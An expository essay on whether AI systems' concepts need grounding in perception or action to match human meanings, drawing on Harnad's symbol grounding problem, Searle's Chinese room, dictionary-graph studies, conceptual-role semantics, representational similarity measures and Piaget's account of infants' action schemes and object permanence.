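# Whether AI systems' concepts need grounding in action or perception to match human meanings

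## What would it mean for a machine's concept to match a human one?

A concept lets a mind or a machine treat different things as one kind and draw inferences about them. Someone with the concept of a cup can group an espresso cup with a plastic beaker, and expects an unfamiliar cup to hold water and to spill if it tips over. People form such concepts while they see, touch and handle things, whereas language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, form whatever concepts they have largely from text. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how much this difference matters. Part of their dispute is an old one about children. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that concepts grow out of the child's own actions, while others derive them from perception. Another part concerns computers and goes back to what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol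 grounding problem, which is how a symbol in a machine can be about anything if the machine connects it only to other symbols.

A child and a machine start from very different places when they learn the word "cup". A child hears it while drinking from a cup, dropping one or reaching for one on a high shelf. Augustine thought he had learned to speak by connecting the sounds his elders made to the objects they pointed at. Wittgenstein objected, as Bylinina (2026) recounts in *Augustinian BabyLM*, that pointing only works if the learner already divides the scene into objects and properties. Someone who points at a cup is also pointing at its handle, its colour and the tea inside. Adults also don't reliably name things as a child looks at them. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), which sets a contest for models that learn from video shot from an infant's viewpoint, describes the input as sparse and only weakly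 aligned with the words.

A text-trained model learns from written language alone, without anyone pointing to things. It starts with a random list of numbers for "cup" and adjusts the list over many sentences to better predict which words appear together, such as "cup" with "tea," "saucer," "spill," "flour" or "World." People who had handled cups wrote most of those sentences, so the text contains traces of their experience with cups. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that if a language model's states come to refer to things, it will be because training turns such traces into stable numerical relations.

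A multimodal model learns from language together with images, sound or video, so it can also learn what cups look like. But photographs do not convey a cup's weight or temperature, and Lake and Murphy (2020) point out in *Word meaning in minds and machines* that images do not directly show functions and goals. An embodied system is a robot or simulated agent whose actions change what it senses next. If it squeezes a paper cup too hard, the cup buckles and the force reading drops. Squeezing cups does not teach a robot the word "cup", though, so somebody has to supply it.

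### Concept, meaning, reference and grounding

Knowing what a word means is different from being able to define it. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes asking university students what "red" means. The question always stumps them, although any of them with working eyesight can pick out red things. Lake and Murphy give the account that most psychologists favour, in which a word's meaning is a pointer from the word to a concept in a network of other knowledge. When someone shouts a warning about a car, the word "car" calls up knowledge that the warning doesn't state, including what cars look like, why they are dangerous and where they drive, and the hearer jumps back onto the pavement.

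Reference is the relation between a word or internal state and the thing in the world it is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, loosely describe it as "hooking onto" the world. The name "Paris" refers to the city, and arguably a map of Paris does too. General words like "cup" are more complicated because the set of existing cups keeps changing as people break cups and make new ones, and nobody has the whole set in their head. Speakers instead have a concept of a cup, which they use to judge whether a new object is one.

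In this dispute, grounding means whatever connects a word or internal state to something other than more words. Researchers use the term for several things. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five, and the dispute is mostly about two of them. Referential grounding connects a representation to the things in the world that it is about. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to the system's own sensing and acting, as when the concept of football involves the feel of kicking and the sight of a pitch. The other three are ties between words ("bachelor" to "unmarried"), the work two speakers do to make sure they have understood each other, and a link from language to a stored database of facts.

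Whether a machine needs referential grounding for its concept to be about cups is a separate question from whether it needs sensorimotor grounding for its concept to resemble ours. Answering one does not settle the other, as maps illustrate. A badly drawn map of Paris is still a map of Paris, while a map of an invented city could match Paris street for street by coincidence and not be about Paris.

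### Three ways to match

A machine's concept of a cup can match a human one in reference, meaning that the machine and the person count the same things as cups. It can match in similarity structure, meaning that for both of them "cup" is close to "mug", further from "saucer" and very far from "justice". Or it can match in use, meaning that it supports the same abilities, such as recognising a cup, inferring that a cracked one will leak and following a request to fetch one.

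None of these has to be all or nothing, because people do not match each other perfectly either. *Word meaning in minds and machines* gives the example of one of its two authors, who admits that he mixes up SUVs and minivans, though others still understand him. If he mixed up SUVs and wheels, they would have to conclude that he was very confused about at least one of the words.

Lake and Murphy list five abilities in using words that any account of word meaning has to support. They illustrate the list with a knife at a family dinner, but it applies fairly easily to cups too.

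| What a word's meaning must support | The case of "cup" |
|---|---|
| Describing a scene in view, or understanding such a description | Remarking that a cup is chipped, or finding the chipped one after hearing the remark |
| Choosing words because of one's own desires, goals or plans | Asking for a cup out of thirst, with no cup in sight |
| Responding appropriately to instructions and requests | Fetching a cup and not a bowl, and keeping it upright if it is full |
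| Producing and understanding new combinations of concepts | Working out that a "tent cup" is probably light and hard to break |
| Changing one's beliefs because of what one hears | Learning that the glaze on some old cups contains lead, and no longer drinking from them |

They do not claim the list is complete. A model that could do all five might still not talk and understand as people do, but they think a model that lacked any of the five would fall far short.

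A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose every cup in a warehouse has a barcode on its base, and a scanner beeps when it reads that code. The scanner identifies the same objects as cups that the staff do, but it contains no information about drinking. A text-trained model, by contrast, might relate "cup" to other concepts just as people do but, without a camera, be unable to tell which object on the table is the cup.

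Lake and Murphy doubt that matching the similarity structure of human concepts, however closely, would be enough to capture the rest of their meaning. Their best evidence is a 1973 study in which psychologists asked people to rate how similar various mammals were and turned the ratings into a spatial map. The map predicted how quickly people could classify the animals, and because it was built from human ratings, it could hardly have matched their similarity structure better. Yet its two main dimensions were size and how predatory the animal was, and nobody could use those to identify a drawing of a single sheep. Telling sheep from goats takes knowledge of their shapes, proportions and parts, most of which the map left out. This limitation applies most clearly to a map with two dimensions. A modern model has thousands, and experiments are needed to find out how much of the missing knowledge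 they hold.

A system can also recognize an object without understanding its function. An image classifier could label ordinary cups without error but fail to label half a coconut shell as a cup when someone drinks from it. In 2020, Lake and Murphy ran a similar test for umbrellas, using photographs of animals sheltering under leaves and flowers. A classifier that was perfect on ordinary umbrellas gave "umbrella" a median rank of 181 among its 1,000 labels. That classifier is now outdated as a guide to what machines can do, but the test is still useful because it separates knowing what a cup or an umbrella looks like from knowing what it is for.

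It would be unfair to apply the test of use by asking a text-trained model to lift a cup. The model has no hand, so its failure is not evidence about its concept, just as a person with both arms in plaster can fail to lift a cup and still know what one is. Lake and Murphy allow for this by asking only that a model's representations contain enough information to describe or act on the world if someone attached suitable cameras and limbs. This rule is sensible but difficult to apply if the attached system needs long training before it can pick up a cup, because the training may have connected an existing concept to the new hand or given the machine a concept it had lacked.

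### Needed, helpful, or needed only when data are short

"Concepts need grounding" can also mean several things. The strong claim is that no system could match human concepts without grounding, however much text it learned from. A single ungrounded system that matched them would refute this claim. Evidence that grounded systems do better would support only the weaker claim that grounding helps.

A middle position is that a learner needs grounding if it has only as much language as a child hears, but not if it has vastly more. In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) estimate that a child hears around a million sentences in the first three years, while a typical language model gets tens of billions. Researchers run a yearly contest to study learning nearer the human scale, and its 2026 announcement, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*,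 treats up to 100 million words as a human-sized amount. In the experiments by Zhuang and colleagues, images helped models learn some aspects of word meaning, but almost only when data were scarce, and text-only models had caught up by 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

Whether grounding helps depends on which ability is tested. Bylinina used pictures to set the starting values for a small model's words, then trained it on about 10 million words of text. Its knowledge of the properties of objects improved, but its grammar did not. Testing only grammar would have suggested that grounding does nothing. This may partly explain why, as *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) notes, visual input has not reliably improved language performance for models with a 100-million-word budget.

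The claim about quantity applies much better to resemblance than to reference. More text can plausibly bring a model's concept of a cup closer to ours. But anyone who thinks text alone has no connection to cups will still think so however much text there is.

### How researchers measure resemblance

Comparisons between people and models rely mostly on two measures. One uses human norms, which are published average ratings of words by many people. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of norms covering about 4,442 words. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting, concrete and easy to imagine they were. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses (touch, hearing, smell,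 sight, taste and sensations inside the body) and through actions of five parts of the body, including the hand and arm.

The experimenters put the same questions to a language model, then compare how the people and the model rank the words on one dimension at a time, such as touch. They usually measure the match with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. A correlation below 1 does not necessarily count against the model, because people disagree among themselves. Xu and colleagues therefore also checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other.

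The prompt for excitement asked how exciting "human beings think each word is". A model can answer that correctly by predicting what people report, much as someone who has never tasted coffee can say that people find it bitter. So a high correlation with human ratings is good evidence that the model has information about those ratings, but weaker evidence that its own concepts have the same make-up as human ones.

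Ratings on separate dimensions can also miss how a concept's features combine. Pasta and roses may both score high for smell, yet people find pasta more like noodles than like roses because of its look and taste. The second measure, representational similarity, captures the overall pattern by measuring how far two systems agree on which concepts are close together and which are far apart. A brain scan and a neural network have no units in common, so researchers can't compare their values directly, but each has its own distances between "dog" and "wolf" and between "dog" and "car". *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) defines the standard procedure as listing the distances for every pair of items in each system, then computing the rank correlation between the two lists. The distances can come from ratings, from people's direct judgements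 of similarity or from a network's internal states. N items give N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a hundred words give 4,950.

Three made-up items are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Pair | Human distance | Human rank | Model distance | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| dog–car | 6 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| wolf–car | 7 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1. With no ties, Spearman's formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1), where d is the difference in rank for each pair and n is the number of pairs. Here that gives 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. The model's distances are larger overall, which makes no difference, since only their order counts. It also puts dog and wolf together and car well away from both, which is surely the main thing to get right, and it still scores only 0.5 because it has the two long distances in the wrong order. (With only three pairs, one such slip costs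 a great deal.)

A system could also score 0.5 if it had exactly the human distances but applied the word "dog" to wolves and "wolf" to dogs. Its list would be 1, 7, 6, which has the same order as the model's 2, 9, 8 and so gets the same score. If dog and wolf were equally far from car, the swap would not change the list, and the score would be a perfect 1. Representational similarity compares the structure of distances between concepts, so even a perfect score does not guarantee that two systems use their words for the same things.

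A single overall score also does not distinguish agreement about closely related concepts from agreement about the broad arrangement of concepts, as *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* points out. A model could score fairly well by separating crockery from animals and still misplace cup, mug and glass relative to one another.

To find out what grounding contributes, researchers want to apply these measures to systems that differ only in grounding. Commercial models rarely meet this condition. The leading systems of 2026 take in images, and their developers also train them to use software tools, so models trained only on text now serve mainly as research comparisons. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which learned from text alone, with their successors GPT-4 and Gemini, which also learned from images. But the companies disclose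 little about training, and each successor may differ from its predecessor in many other ways. Small models built for the purpose allow a cleaner comparison. Bylinina kept the architecture, the text and the training objective the same and changed only the starting values of some words. However, a model trained on 10 million words may be a poor guide to one trained on trillions.

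## Why might symbols need a connection to the world?

When the symbol grounding problem got its name in the late 1980s, many of the programs that researchers hoped would one day think worked by rearranging symbols. Suppose one contains the lines "every CUP is a CONTAINER" and "item 5 is a CUP", along with a rule for combining such lines. It will print "item 5 is a CONTAINER", which looks like knowledge about cups. But a programmer could replace CUP with G17 and CONTAINER with G42 throughout, and the program would run the same way, because the rule only checks whether the symbols' shapes match.

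Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, calls a program of this kind a symbol system. Its symbols are arbitrary marks, and explicit rules, themselves written in symbols, combine them into strings based only on their shape. People can consistently interpret the whole system as being about something. A thermostat is not a symbol system because it contains no explicit rule such as "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", though it behaves as if it followed one. Harnad asks how the symbols could mean anything to the system itself, not only to the people who read its output.

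### A locked room and a dictionary

He started from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle discusses a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Readers infer that he didn't eat it, and the program could do the same because its programmers had given it information about restaurants.

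Searle imagines doing the program's job by hand. He sits in a locked room, knowing no Chinese, and receives three batches of Chinese writing which, unknown to him, are background information, a story and some questions. He identifies the symbols by shape and follows English rules to choose which ones to hand back. Eventually nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't know that the story involves a hamburger. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, since he is running one without understanding the Chinese.

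Harnad's example is a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every entry explains one string of unknown characters with another. This would be hard for someone learning Chinese as a second language, although codebreakers have done similar things with ancient scripts by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, and he adds in a footnote that the entire body of Chinese literature would not help either. That footnote matters more now than it did in 1990. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the problem has persisted as a worry about language models, and Harnad discussed ChatGPT in *Language Writ Large* (2024).

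The argument behind both examples has four premises:

1. A symbol system handles its symbols purely by their shapes, which are arbitrary.
2. The shapes and rules do not determine what the symbols mean. People who use the system supply the meanings.
3. Connecting a symbol to more symbols, however many, does not change this, because the new symbols have the same problem.
4. A person's thoughts mean something without anyone outside to interpret them.

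A mind therefore cannot be only a symbol system, and at least some of its symbols must get their meaning from something other than symbols.

Symbol systems, by definition, manipulate symbols by their shape, and few people doubt that their own thoughts mean something. The dispute is over the other two premises, that shapes and rules don't determine what symbols mean and that adding more symbols doesn't help. Searle's room makes the first seem obvious, and the dictionary does the same for the second. The argument applies only to minds and models of minds. Harnad thought a program could be useful without grounding, and gave an automated dictionary as an example.

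### From horses to zebras

Harnad's proposed solution begins with two human abilities. People can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are, which he calls discrimination. They can also recognise both as horses, which he calls identification.

Discrimination needs only what Harnad calls iconic representations. When a horse casts a shape on the retina, the system keeps a copy of that shape. It can then lay one copy over another and register how much they differ. But these copies don't work for identification, because a horse looks different from the front, from the side and from far away. There are endlessly many copies, and they blend into those of mules and donkeys.

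Identification therefore needs a second kind of representation, which Harnad calls categorical. A detector filters the copies and keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever the system might confuse them with. Evolution may have supplied some detectors, but most have to be learned. The system guesses what it is looking at, finds out whether it was right, and adjusts. Harnad suggested using a neural network for this. He thought the grounding problem in its original form did not apply to networks, because they were not symbol systems, but he also thought they could not combine names into statements as people do.

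The system next attaches a name to the detector, so that it produces "horse" when it sees a horse. The name is only a label until the system can combine it with other names to say something. For example, a system with detectors for horses and for stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes". Someone who learned the word this way could recognise a zebra at first sight.

Renaming the symbols no longer disconnects them from the world. If a programmer changed "horse" to G17 throughout, the system would still produce G17 whenever a horse went past.

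"Horse" has direct grounding in this example, because a detector connects it to horses. "Zebra" has indirect grounding, because the system learned it from words already connected to the world. Indirect grounding can even give meaning to words for things nobody could perceive. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, invent the "peekaboo-unicorn", a one-horned horse that vanishes whenever anyone aims their senses or an instrument at it. Anyone who understands that description knows what the word means. Descriptions can also save people from dangerous experiments, as when a starving person is told that the striped grey mushrooms are poisonous before eating any.

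It is less clear whether detectors explain how words refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière classify this proposal as sensorimotor grounding and argue that it fails to solve the symbol grounding problem. One difficulty comes up in Harnad's footnotes, where he takes an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People might have first used the word "gold" for lumps of fool's gold, so their detectors would have learned the features of the wrong material. Harnad accepts that "gold" would still have been the right word for what they were trying to pick out. If so, the detector gives the word some connection to the world but does not fully determine what the word refers to.

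### How few words would need direct grounding?

If words can inherit grounding, a learner might need to learn only a few of them from direct experience. Harnad and several colleagues turned this into a mathematical question about dictionaries. They draw an arrow from each word to every word whose definition uses it, and assume that a learner can pick up a new word only after learning every word in its definition. Here is a made-up dictionary of six words. The last column leaves out grammatical words such as "not", "what" and "do".

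| Word | Definition | Words the learner must already know |
|---|---|---|
| mug | a big cup | big, cup |
| cup | what you can drink from | drink |
| drink | what you do with a liquid | liquid |
| liquid | what you can drink | drink |
| big | not small | small |
| small | not big | big |

A learner who knows none of these words can't get started. If she learns "drink" by drinking, she can look up "liquid" and "cup". If she also learns "big" by comparing things, she can look up "small" and then "mug". Those two words are enough for the whole dictionary. She needs one word from each of its two separate loops, "drink" with "liquid" and "big" with "small". Either word in a loop will do, so there are four smallest sets. Learning "cup" and "mug" by handling cups and mugs wouldn't help her with the other four words.

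Graph theorists call a set of points that includes at least one from every loop a feedback vertex set, and a smallest such set is a minimum feedback vertex set. In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008) prove that feedback vertex sets are exactly the sets of words from which a learner can reach the whole dictionary. A learner who knows no word in a loop can never learn one by look-up, because the definition of the first one she learned would have to use another word in the loop that she didn't yet know. If she knows at least one word in every loop, the unknown words form no loops among themselves, so at least one of them must have a definition made up entirely of known words. Once she learns that word, the same reasoning applies to the rest.

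Finding a smallest set in a real dictionary is much harder, since the known methods can take impractically long on large networks. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues first shrink the problem by deleting words that appear in no definition, then words that only the deleted ones had needed, and so on. (In the example, "mug" goes first and then "cup".) They call what remains the Kernel. The smallest sets are then only a small fraction of the dictionary:

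| Dictionary | Words counted | Kernel | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (8.9%) | 373 (1.5%) |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (7.5%) | 452 (1.5%) |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (11.5%) | 1,094 (1.3%) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12.0%) | 1,396 (1.5%) |

For the two larger dictionaries, the last column gives the smallest sets the researchers found after several days of computing, and the true minimum may be slightly lower. Each dictionary has a vast number of smallest sets, so the calculation does not identify one list of words that everybody must learn from experience.

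The researchers expected the Kernel to contain words that children learn early and that refer to concrete things. The results supported the first expectation more strongly. Most of the Kernel is a large, tightly connected part called the Core, whose words people learn earlier and use more often than words elsewhere in the dictionary. But Core words are no more concrete than words outside the Kernel. The Kernel's more concrete words lie in small clusters around the Core, and every smallest set includes words from both the Core and these clusters. The differences are modest, and those in age and concreteness shrink considerably after accounting for how often people use each word.

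The table does not show that a person needs direct experience of about 1.5% of words. The calculation uses only the first meaning of each word, although definitions often rely on others. For example, Blondin Massé and colleagues mention a dictionary that defines "dominant" as the fifth note of a musical scale and lists 16 meanings of "scale". They also point out that people can often follow a definition without knowing every word in it, which could make the necessary set smaller. On the other hand, definitions are usually approximate, so a horse in a striped blanket fits "horse with stripes" quite well. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think people almost certainly don't learn one smallest set by experience and everything else by definition. They think people mix the two throughout their lives, and insist only that some words must be learned from experience first.

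### Could the whole room understand Chinese?

A well-known objection to Searle, the "systems reply", is that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and a lot of scratch paper. According to this reply, the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not, much as a person can understand a sentence although no single brain cell does.

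Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that his head would now contain two systems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle finds this absurd, because the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system has only rules about which squiggle follows which.

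Searle's answer is weaker than he thinks. A person's head contains many processes he knows nothing about, so his failure to understand Chinese does not prove that nothing in him understands it. But Searle is right that the systems reply gives little reason to believe in a second understander apart from its good answers, and whether good answers are enough was the original question. Even if the whole system does understand something, defenders of the reply still have to explain what makes one of its symbols refer to hamburgers and not to bicycles.

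### Could relations among words be enough?

Some philosophers explain meaning without appealing to the things words refer to. On the inferential-role view, also called conceptual-role semantics, a word or thought gets its meaning from the part it plays in reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives "vixen" as a simplified example. Having the concept means being ready to infer that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal. *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* uses this view against Searle, arguing that rules for handling symbols are enough for meaning because the meaning of any expression is its role in the complete system of expressions.

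If this is right, the third premise of the grounding argument is false. The circularity of dictionary definitions doesn't save the premise, because circular definitions can sometimes fix an answer. The equations x = y + 1 and y = 3 − x define each unknown in terms of the other, yet x must be 2 and y must be 1. A learner who could only look up one definition after another would never reach that answer, but one who considered both equations together would. Real learners and language models can compare many sentences at once. So the dictionary-graph result applies to learning by look-up, and does not prove that relations among words can never determine meaning.

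But only someone who already knows what the numbers and the plus sign mean can solve the equations. In the six-word dictionary, no word's meaning is known in advance, and the definitions fit more than one interpretation. If "big" meant small and "small" meant big, every definition would still be true, provided that "mug" meant a small cup. A larger dictionary would rule out many such swaps, perhaps all of them. But the pattern of relations among its words would still not, on its own, be about cups, since one could give each word a number and say that the same relations held among the numbers.

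The inferential-role view works best for logical words. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* gives the example of a mental symbol AND, which picks out conjunction if a thinker who accepts P and accepts Q goes on to accept "P AND Q", and a thinker who accepts "P AND Q" goes on to accept each part. "And" doesn't have to refer to any object in the world, so its role in reasoning is plausibly enough to give it its meaning. But the inferences that connect "vixen" to "female fox" and "mammal" have the same pattern as those that connect "ewe" to "female sheep" and "mammal". This pattern can distinguish foxes from sheep only if "fox" or "sheep" already has a meaning, or if many more inferences are included.

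Letting in more inferences raises a further problem. LePore (1998) points out that versions of the view differ on which inferences make up a word's meaning. If every inference counts, two people who disagree about whether cups need handles have slightly different concepts of a cup. That might be acceptable if concepts only need to be similar, but a theorist who wants people to share exactly the same concept has to say which inferences count.

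Many inferentialists, however, already give concepts some connection to the world. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, includes in a thought's role the effects it would have had if the stimuli had been different. A passage from Gilbert Harman's side of the debate, in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, rejects the idea that conceptual role is purely internal. Two-factor theories combine an internal role with a relation to things outside. These versions are compatible with Harnad's argument, and only the purely internal version contradicts it. That version seems much more promising as an account of how a machine's concepts could be arranged like ours than of how they could be about the same things.

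### Is sensing enough, or must a system act?

Another reply to Searle is that putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs would supply the missing connection. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot, doing the computer's job. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this. He is still matching shapes, so he concludes that adding cameras and motors to the program does not add understanding.

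Harnad would agree that plugging a camera into a finished symbol system isn't enough, because he thought it was much harder than that to pick out the things the symbols refer to. In Searle's robot, the camera turns scenes into symbols before they reach the man inside, so he does only the symbolic part of the processing. In Harnad's proposed system, much of the processing happens in sensory copies and learned detectors, which aren't symbols. He held that a machine with all of our abilities to deal with objects as well as words would be grounded in the world, but conceded that it might still lack subjective meaning.

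He says little about acting. His horse example involves only looking, and a footnote explains that he leaves aside motor skills, though they are no doubt just as important, because he assumes that his account of the senses will carry over to them. Action comes in mainly as a way to check a guess. For example, a person who learns about mushrooms by trial and error has to eat some. But a network that sorts photographs can be corrected with labels that people wrote, without touching anything. If its horse detector is good enough to ground the word "horse", then a system needs to sense and be corrected, and acting is only one way to get the corrections.

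"Cup" is a harder case than "horse", because even a coconut shell can serve as one. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues go further than the 1990 paper by describing categorising as doing the right thing with the right kind of thing, which, before there are words, means eating it, avoiding it or handling it. On this account, what a creature can do affects which kinds it has reason to tell apart. But a creature could still learn to recognise those kinds by watching others eat, avoid and handle things, so the account alone does not show that it must act.

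## How did Piaget think concepts grow out of action?

Piaget gave action a much larger role than Harnad, who treated it mainly as a way to check a guess about something already in view. Piaget thought young babies see shapes that come and go, without any idea that things still exist when out of sight. In his view, they have to build that idea from their own movements, and he traced the ideas of space, number and quantity to the same source.

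Much of Piaget's evidence about babies appears in *The Construction of Reality in the Child* (1954). He and his wife Valentine made these observations by watching their own children, according to the Centre Jean Piaget in Geneva (2024). The book gives the children's names, Jacqueline, Lucienne and Laurent, and their ages to the day.

### Grasping meets looking

Piaget's unit of knowledge is the action scheme. In *Piaget's Theory*, Piaget (1976) defines it as whatever someone can repeat and generalise in an action. The scheme of pushing, for example, is what all pushing has in common, whether with a stick or another tool. He distinguishes a scheme from a schema, his term for a simplified picture such as the map of a town.

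At two months and seven days, Piaget's son Laurent held a sheet for a moment, let it go and grasped it again, as he did constantly with things at that age. The day before, he had looked for an electric kettle whose lid Piaget was shaking, and found it. So he had a scheme for grasping and a scheme for looking, but it would be some time before seeing a thing led him to grasp it.

When Laurent closes his hand on something new, such as a doll, he assimilates it to grasping, meaning he treats it as one more thing to grasp. Accommodation is the change this makes to the scheme, since a doll takes a wider grip than a sheet. Piaget's own example is a baby who sucks his thumb with different movements from those he uses at the breast. Piaget thinks assimilation and accommodation always occur together, since a baby can learn only by changing schemes he already has.

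Piaget sums up assimilation in a formula, T + I → AT + E. T is the existing structure, I is what it takes in, and E is what it leaves out. AT is the structure afterwards, with A greater than 1 to show that it has grown. In his example, someone has sorted objects into two classes, and adding new objects raises the number of classes to four. E is the properties of the new objects that the sorting ignores because they don't matter for it. The formula is a shorthand, since nobody could put numbers into it. E is important because treating different things as one kind always means ignoring some of their differences.

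Babies exercise their schemes through what Piaget calls circular reactions, repeating an action because they like its result. In a primary circular reaction, the result is in the baby's own body, as when Laurent repeatedly clasps and separates his hands. In a secondary one, the result is in the baby's surroundings, as when a baby pulls a cord to shake the rattles hanging from the cradle. A tertiary one is closer to an experiment, because the baby varies the action to see what will happen.

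Between three and six months, babies begin to grasp what they see and to bring what they touch in front of their eyes. Piaget explains this as the schemes of looking and grasping assimilating each other, so that the baby treats whatever he grasps as something to look at and whatever he sees as something to grasp. A rattle now belongs to both schemes, so seeing it leads him to expect how it will feel. Babies coordinate sight and hearing earlier, in the same way. When Piaget stopped shaking a kettle lid, his son Laurent looked at him for a moment and then back at the silent kettle, as if he expected more noise from it.

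Piaget doesn't think this is enough to give Laurent the idea of a kettle that he can both see and hear. He thinks that Laurent, at this age, is only trying to see what he hears, and that the sight may seem to Laurent to be a product of his effort to look. On this account, Laurent recognises his own response before he recognises the kettle.

An observation in *La construction du réel*, the French original of the book, shows why Piaget thought so. When his son Laurent was six months and twelve days old, Piaget balanced a rattle on the hood of the cradle. Laurent shook himself, the rattle fell in front of his face, and he grabbed it. This happened five or six times. When the rattle then fell out of sight, Laurent looked for it in the usual place, and if it wasn't there he shook himself again. But when Piaget knocked it down unexpectedly, Laurent didn't look for it. Piaget concludes that Laurent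 treated the whole routine of shaking and grabbing as lasting, rather than the rattle itself.

Piaget says less about how a routine like this could lead a baby to sort things into kinds. Von Glasersfeld (1991), in *Abstraction, Re-Presentation, and Reflection*, interprets a scheme as having three parts: a situation the baby recognises, an activity, and a result the baby expects. For Laurent, these would be seeing a rattle on the hood, shaking himself, and having the rattle drop within reach. If a rattle tied to the hood did not drop, his surprise might draw his attention to the string, and afterwards he might shake himself only for rattles without a string. He would then be distinguishing two kinds of rattle by what he could do with them.

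### How babies come to believe in lasting objects

Piaget divides the growth of the object concept into six stages, according to what babies do when something disappears.

| Stage | Approximate age | What the baby does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | First months | Keeps looking or groping where the thing was, then gives up |
| 3 | From the start of reaching (3–6 months) to 9–10 months | Continues a movement already begun, but does not lift a cover |
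| 4 | From 9–10 months to about 12 months | Searches behind covers, but may go back to where an earlier search worked |
| 5 | About 12–18 months | Keeps track of moves that were in view, but not of hidden ones |
| 6 | From 16–18 months | Works out where a thing must have gone, even if the move was hidden |

The ages are only rough averages, as *La psychologie de l'enfant*, a later book that Piaget wrote with Bärbel Inhelder, warns its readers.

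At seven months and five days, in the third stage, Laurent dropped a cigarette box that he had been swinging. He looked at his empty hand for a long time, swung it again and looked at it once more. Piaget, who was there, was sure that Laurent was trying to bring the box back. For Laurent, the box was "at the disposal" of the swinging, as Piaget put it, and not yet a thing that could be somewhere else.

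Piaget tested his daughter Jacqueline at nine months by putting an eraser on her lap and hiding it behind his hand as she reached for it. Over about ten trials, she kept reaching until she got the eraser if her fingers had already touched it, and drew her hand back if they hadn't. She showed no interest in his hand, so he ruled out distraction. Once hidden, the eraser seemed to exist for her only while she was in contact with it.

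One objection is that babies know a hidden object is still there but lack the skill to get it. Piaget replies that they would then start searching under covers as soon as they could grasp what they saw, whereas his children took several more months. His argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because removing a cover to reach something else takes two actions in the right order, while grasping takes only one. Later experimenters, using other tests, have also disputed his timetable.

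The typical mistake of the fourth stage is searching in the wrong place. Piaget describes an eleven-month-old who had fetched a ball from under an armchair. When the ball later rolled under a low sofa, the child looked there, couldn't find it, and went back to look under the armchair. Piaget takes this as a sign that the child still thought the ball's position depended on his own action, so searching where he had found it before should work again. But the child looked under the sofa first, so he must have registered where the ball went. He may have gone back to the armchair as a last resort, as adults do when they recheck a pocket they have already searched.

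### The group of displacements

To avoid that mistake reliably, a child has to treat the ball's position as the result of the ball's movements, whatever she has done. Piaget thinks this requires what mathematicians call a group, which is a set of things with a way of combining them that meets four conditions. Here the things are displacements, or changes of position. He writes AB for the displacement from A to B, and 0 for staying put.

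Suppose a child moves between an armchair (A), a sofa 3 metres east of it (B) and a door 4 metres north of the sofa (C).

| Condition | Piaget's equation | The child's movements |
|---|---|---|
| Any two displacements combine into another | AB + BC = AC | Going to the sofa and then to the door takes her 3 metres east and 4 metres north, and so does going straight to the door |
| Every displacement has an inverse | AB + BA = 0 | Going to the sofa and back leaves her where she started |
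| One displacement changes nothing | AB + 0 = AB | Going to the sofa and staying there still leaves her at the sofa |
| The grouping of displacements makes no difference | AC + CD = AB + BD | See below |

The last condition is the least obvious. It concerns a journey in three legs, AB + BC + CD. Combining the first two legs gives AC + CD, combining the last two gives AB + BD, and the condition is that these are equal. With only three places, D can be the armchair again. The child goes from the armchair to the sofa, then to the door, then back to the armchair. She can think of this as getting to the door and coming back (AC + CA) or as getting to the sofa and coming back by way of the door (AB + BA), and both come to 0.

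The equations describe where she ends up, not how far she walks. The route by the sofa is 7 metres and the direct route to the door is 5, but the displacement is the same. So if a table blocks the direct route, a child whose movements form a group can make a detour round it and still arrive at the door.

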